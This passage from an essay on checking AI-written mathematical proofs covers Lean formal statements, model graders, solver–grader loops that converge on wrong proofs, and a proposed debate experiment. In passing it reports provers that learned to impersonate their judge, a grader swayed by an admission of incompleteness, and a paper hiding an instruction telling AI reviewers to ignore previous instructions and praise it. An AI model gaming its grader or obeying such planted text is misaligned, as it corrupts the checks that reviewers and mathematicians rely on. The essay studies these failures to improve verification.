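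Thirty referees working for two days put in 60 days of work, about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, specialists would need about 1,100 days of work to check OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, even if none exceeded First Proof's 12-page limit. The organisers had also gathered the referees in one building. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that refereeing an ordinary proof takes half a year or more. Abouzaid told Harvard's Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions" (*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*).

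### What Lean checks and what it leaves to readers

Lean can remove most of this work, but according to its reference manual, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one.

The earlier question asked how many three-digit numbers contain a 7, and the right answer is 252. If the formal version covered all whole numbers below 1,000 instead, Lean would accept a correct proof of 271, the answer two provers reached earlier by the same misreading.

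Mismatches in research are harder to see. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In the formal statement, the density of a packing within a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c can differ from one packing to another. The intended statement requires a single c for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", just as "every number has a larger number" differs from "some number is larger than every number". The formal version still implies that no infinite packing has a limiting density above π/√18, but it is weaker than intended, and a proof checker would still accept it.

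The amount a person has to read can be small. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with complete Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proof but only 55.6 kilobytes of formal statements, about a quarter of one per cent of the total. However, the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI had written itself instead of using those in Mathlib, the library that Lean users share. Somebody has to compare each of these with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's own records, only AI agents had reviewed them.

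One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic soon objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others disagreed, and the dispute was still going on four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. This makes the objection hard to sustain against the formal proof, because Lean would have rejected the use of a lemma that did not apply to those groups. An error in one of the statement's 21 other new definitions would be a more serious problem.

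The Riemann hypothesis caused no such argument, because Alpöge proved a statement already in Mathlib. Volunteers rebuilt the proof on their own machines and ran several independent checkers. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, concludes that choosing the formal statement is now the real review.

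A faulty kernel is a smaller worry than a faulty statement. After developers found bugs in Lean's kernel in August 2026, they added four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the new kernels has a formal proof of its own consistency. A false proof would now pass every kernel only if a bug affected several separately written programs in the same way.

A paper's Lean code also may not cover its main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

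More papers will probably come with full formal proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formalise their own results. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a large coordinated effort but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

### How well models grade proofs

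A cheaper option is to have a model read the prose. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared five models with human graders on 200 solutions to olympiad problems. Each model also received a correct reference solution. Four of the five agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision in 84–88% of cases, but a judge that failed every solution would have agreed in 71.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 for the model that agreed most often.

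The strictest rule passed a solution only if three inexpensive models all approved it. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, human graders had failed about one in seven of those it passed. The published figures imply that the rule passed about 7% of the wrong solutions and 78% of the right ones. If a judge with these error rates read 1,000 research proofs, only 100 of them right, it would pass about 78 right proofs and 61 wrong ones. Nearly half of the proofs it passed would be wrong.

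Research proofs also lack a reference solution, and Grayzel makes no claim about judging without one. On the same benchmark, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (*Escaping the Cognitive Well*, 2026) tested a deliberately strict grader that had no reference solution. It used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and passed 17.2% of the solutions that people had failed while rejecting 26.1% of those they had passed. AEGIS-D, the five-agent checker described earlier, also works without a known answer, but its test covered only competition problems.

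A manuscript can also contain text aimed at the judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and review it favourably. Hiding such an instruction is a manual version of what Google DeepMind's provers learned to do when they impersonated the judge.

### When solver and grader settle on the same wrong proof

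Many systems for hard problems pair a solver with a grader, usually copies of the same model. The solver writes a proof, the grader lists its faults, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it. Dang and colleagues point out that this can produce a wrong proof whose remaining faults are ones the grader cannot detect. They call this a cognitive well. They cite an earlier test of one such system on 30 advanced olympiad problems. On 28 of them, the grader gave the final proof full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong.

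When Dang and colleagues ran the same system once, it failed less often. It finished 15 problems, and an automatic grader with reference solutions gave 14 of them full marks, though this grader misses some errors. The fifteenth solution began with an admission that it was incomplete and a list of two results it had proved. In 20 further checks, the system's own grader accepted this solution six times. When the researchers deleted the admission, the grader never accepted it. Apparently the grader had been checking the two partial results, not whether they solved the problem.

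Their remedy takes the doubtful claims out of the proof:

1. Four solvers write proofs, and a strict grader lists the gaps. The system accepts a proof if it gets full marks three times.
2. If none does, a model picks out up to three unproved claims on which the best attempts depend.
3. New copies of the model receive each claim without the surrounding proof. Some try to prove it, and others try to prove its negation.
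4. The solvers start again with whatever the copies have proved.

In the earlier false proof about divisibility by 12, the extracted claim would be that a number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. A grader who has just read a fluent proof may accept this as a textbook fact. A model asked only to disprove it would soon try 6 × 6 = 36, which is divisible by 12 even though 6 is not.

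With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the system scored 67.1% on the 30 advanced problems at about $31 per problem. To test the extraction step, Dang and colleagues removed it and kept the computing budget the same. Scores fell on several problems, in five cases to 0 or 1 out of 7. In one run, the internal grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong solution, and the system made no further progress. These comparisons are biased towards the extraction step because the researchers chose problems that the full system had already solved after proving at least one extracted claim.

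Two of the researchers behind this system also developed the Princeton entry in First Proof, which has the same name, Momus. Referees rejected nine of its ten solutions. Its developers report that timeouts corrupted parts of the run, and it used a different underlying model from the other three systems, so the result does not show how well the method itself works. But it provides no evidence that success on olympiad problems carries over to research.

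### Judging one named error

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests an idea close to debate's premise, that a model judges a specific objection better than a whole argument, on research proofs. In their system, OSVerify, one model examines the whole proof, then its halves and quarters, and lists possible errors. A validator receives the full proof with one proposed error and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or fatal. It judges each error 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any one error are "fatal".

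The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models and allowed them to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On solutions from the first round of First Proof, gpt-oss-120b caught 35.9% of the invalid ones when it voted repeatedly on the whole proof and 58.0% when it judged proposed errors. Training the validator raised the latter figure to 62.3%. Detection rates on new proofs may be lower, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using the valid proofs in the test set.

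Nie and colleagues also give a formula for how much reading this saves. If a share p of the proofs is valid, the number an expert must read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − share of invalid proofs caught) / (p × share of valid proofs kept).

With p = 10% and 95% of valid proofs kept, the expert reads about seven proofs for each valid one after voting and about five after OSVerify. This reduction is useful, but most of the proofs the expert reads are still wrong.

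With stronger models, OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers reviewed. Human experts confirmed the errors, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. OSVerify's objections can therefore be useful even when the theorem is true.

### Where a debate could help

OSVerify has something like a critic but no prover to answer its objections. A prover's answers would matter most for prose proofs without a complete formal version. If a critic objects that a cited paper does not contain the quoted theorem, the prover can give the page or prove the theorem itself. If it does neither, a judge with little expertise can reject the step. The claim about random processes is harder to judge, but the critic could put the cited result next to the sentence that uses it, so that the judge only has to compare "everywhere" with "almost everywhere".

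In the matroid problem, however, neither side could have proved or refuted the missing fact within a short debate, so the judge would have had to guess between right and wrong. A debate about research therefore needs a verdict such as "not established", which would let the judge refer the disputed step to a specialist, who would start from one claim instead of 12 pages.

The prover could also answer an objection with a Lean proof of the disputed lemma alone, so that the judge only has to check the lemma's statement. Fukui's experience suggests why this might work. He had submitted a long proof about magic squares of square numbers, and a reviewer doubted the result but did not look for the error. A critic facing an obfuscated argument is in much the same position. The reviewer advised formalising the proof, which exposed an unproved assumption in the manuscript. As complete formal proofs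 become easier to produce, there will be less need for debates of this kind.

Disputes over what a formal statement means will remain. In such a dispute, a critic could look for an object that the formal definition treats wrongly. In the count that gave 271, it could point to the number 7, which anyone can see does not have three digits. For the Connes result, it would have to find such an object for one of the 22 definitions. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because the machine would first need a formal version of the question. Their argument implies that a person must make the final decision, but a critic could still help that person search the 22 definitions. A critic's failure to find a mismatch is reassuring only if the critic is good at finding them.

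A reader also cannot understand a proof from a verdict on one step. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and argues that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for the sceptic. Debate restores this dialogue, but a judge who reads only the disputed lines would learn little about why the theorem is true.

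### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested judged debate on research-level proofs. First Proof provides most of the material for such a test, since its referees wrote reports explaining what was wrong with each solution. Those reports have been public since June 2026, so newer models may have trained on them. It would be safer to use a new batch of problems and hide the referees' verdicts until the debates were over.

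The judges could be mathematicians from neighbouring fields, who can follow a proof but would not normally referee it. Each would see a given solution in only one form: alone, with the prover's unopposed defence, with a critic's objections, or with the objections and the prover's replies. All judges would have the same amount of time. Comparing the last two forms would show whether the replies help. The researchers could score the verdicts with Youden's J and record whether a judge who rejected a proof had found the same gap as the referees. The researchers should tell some critics to attack every solution, because a critic trained to win would probably do so.

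The main obstacle is the small number of graded proofs. With 39 solutions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 290 solutions, or about 440 days of refereeing at First Proof's pace. More would be needed if the set included several solutions to the same problem, because these often fail at the same step and so add less information.
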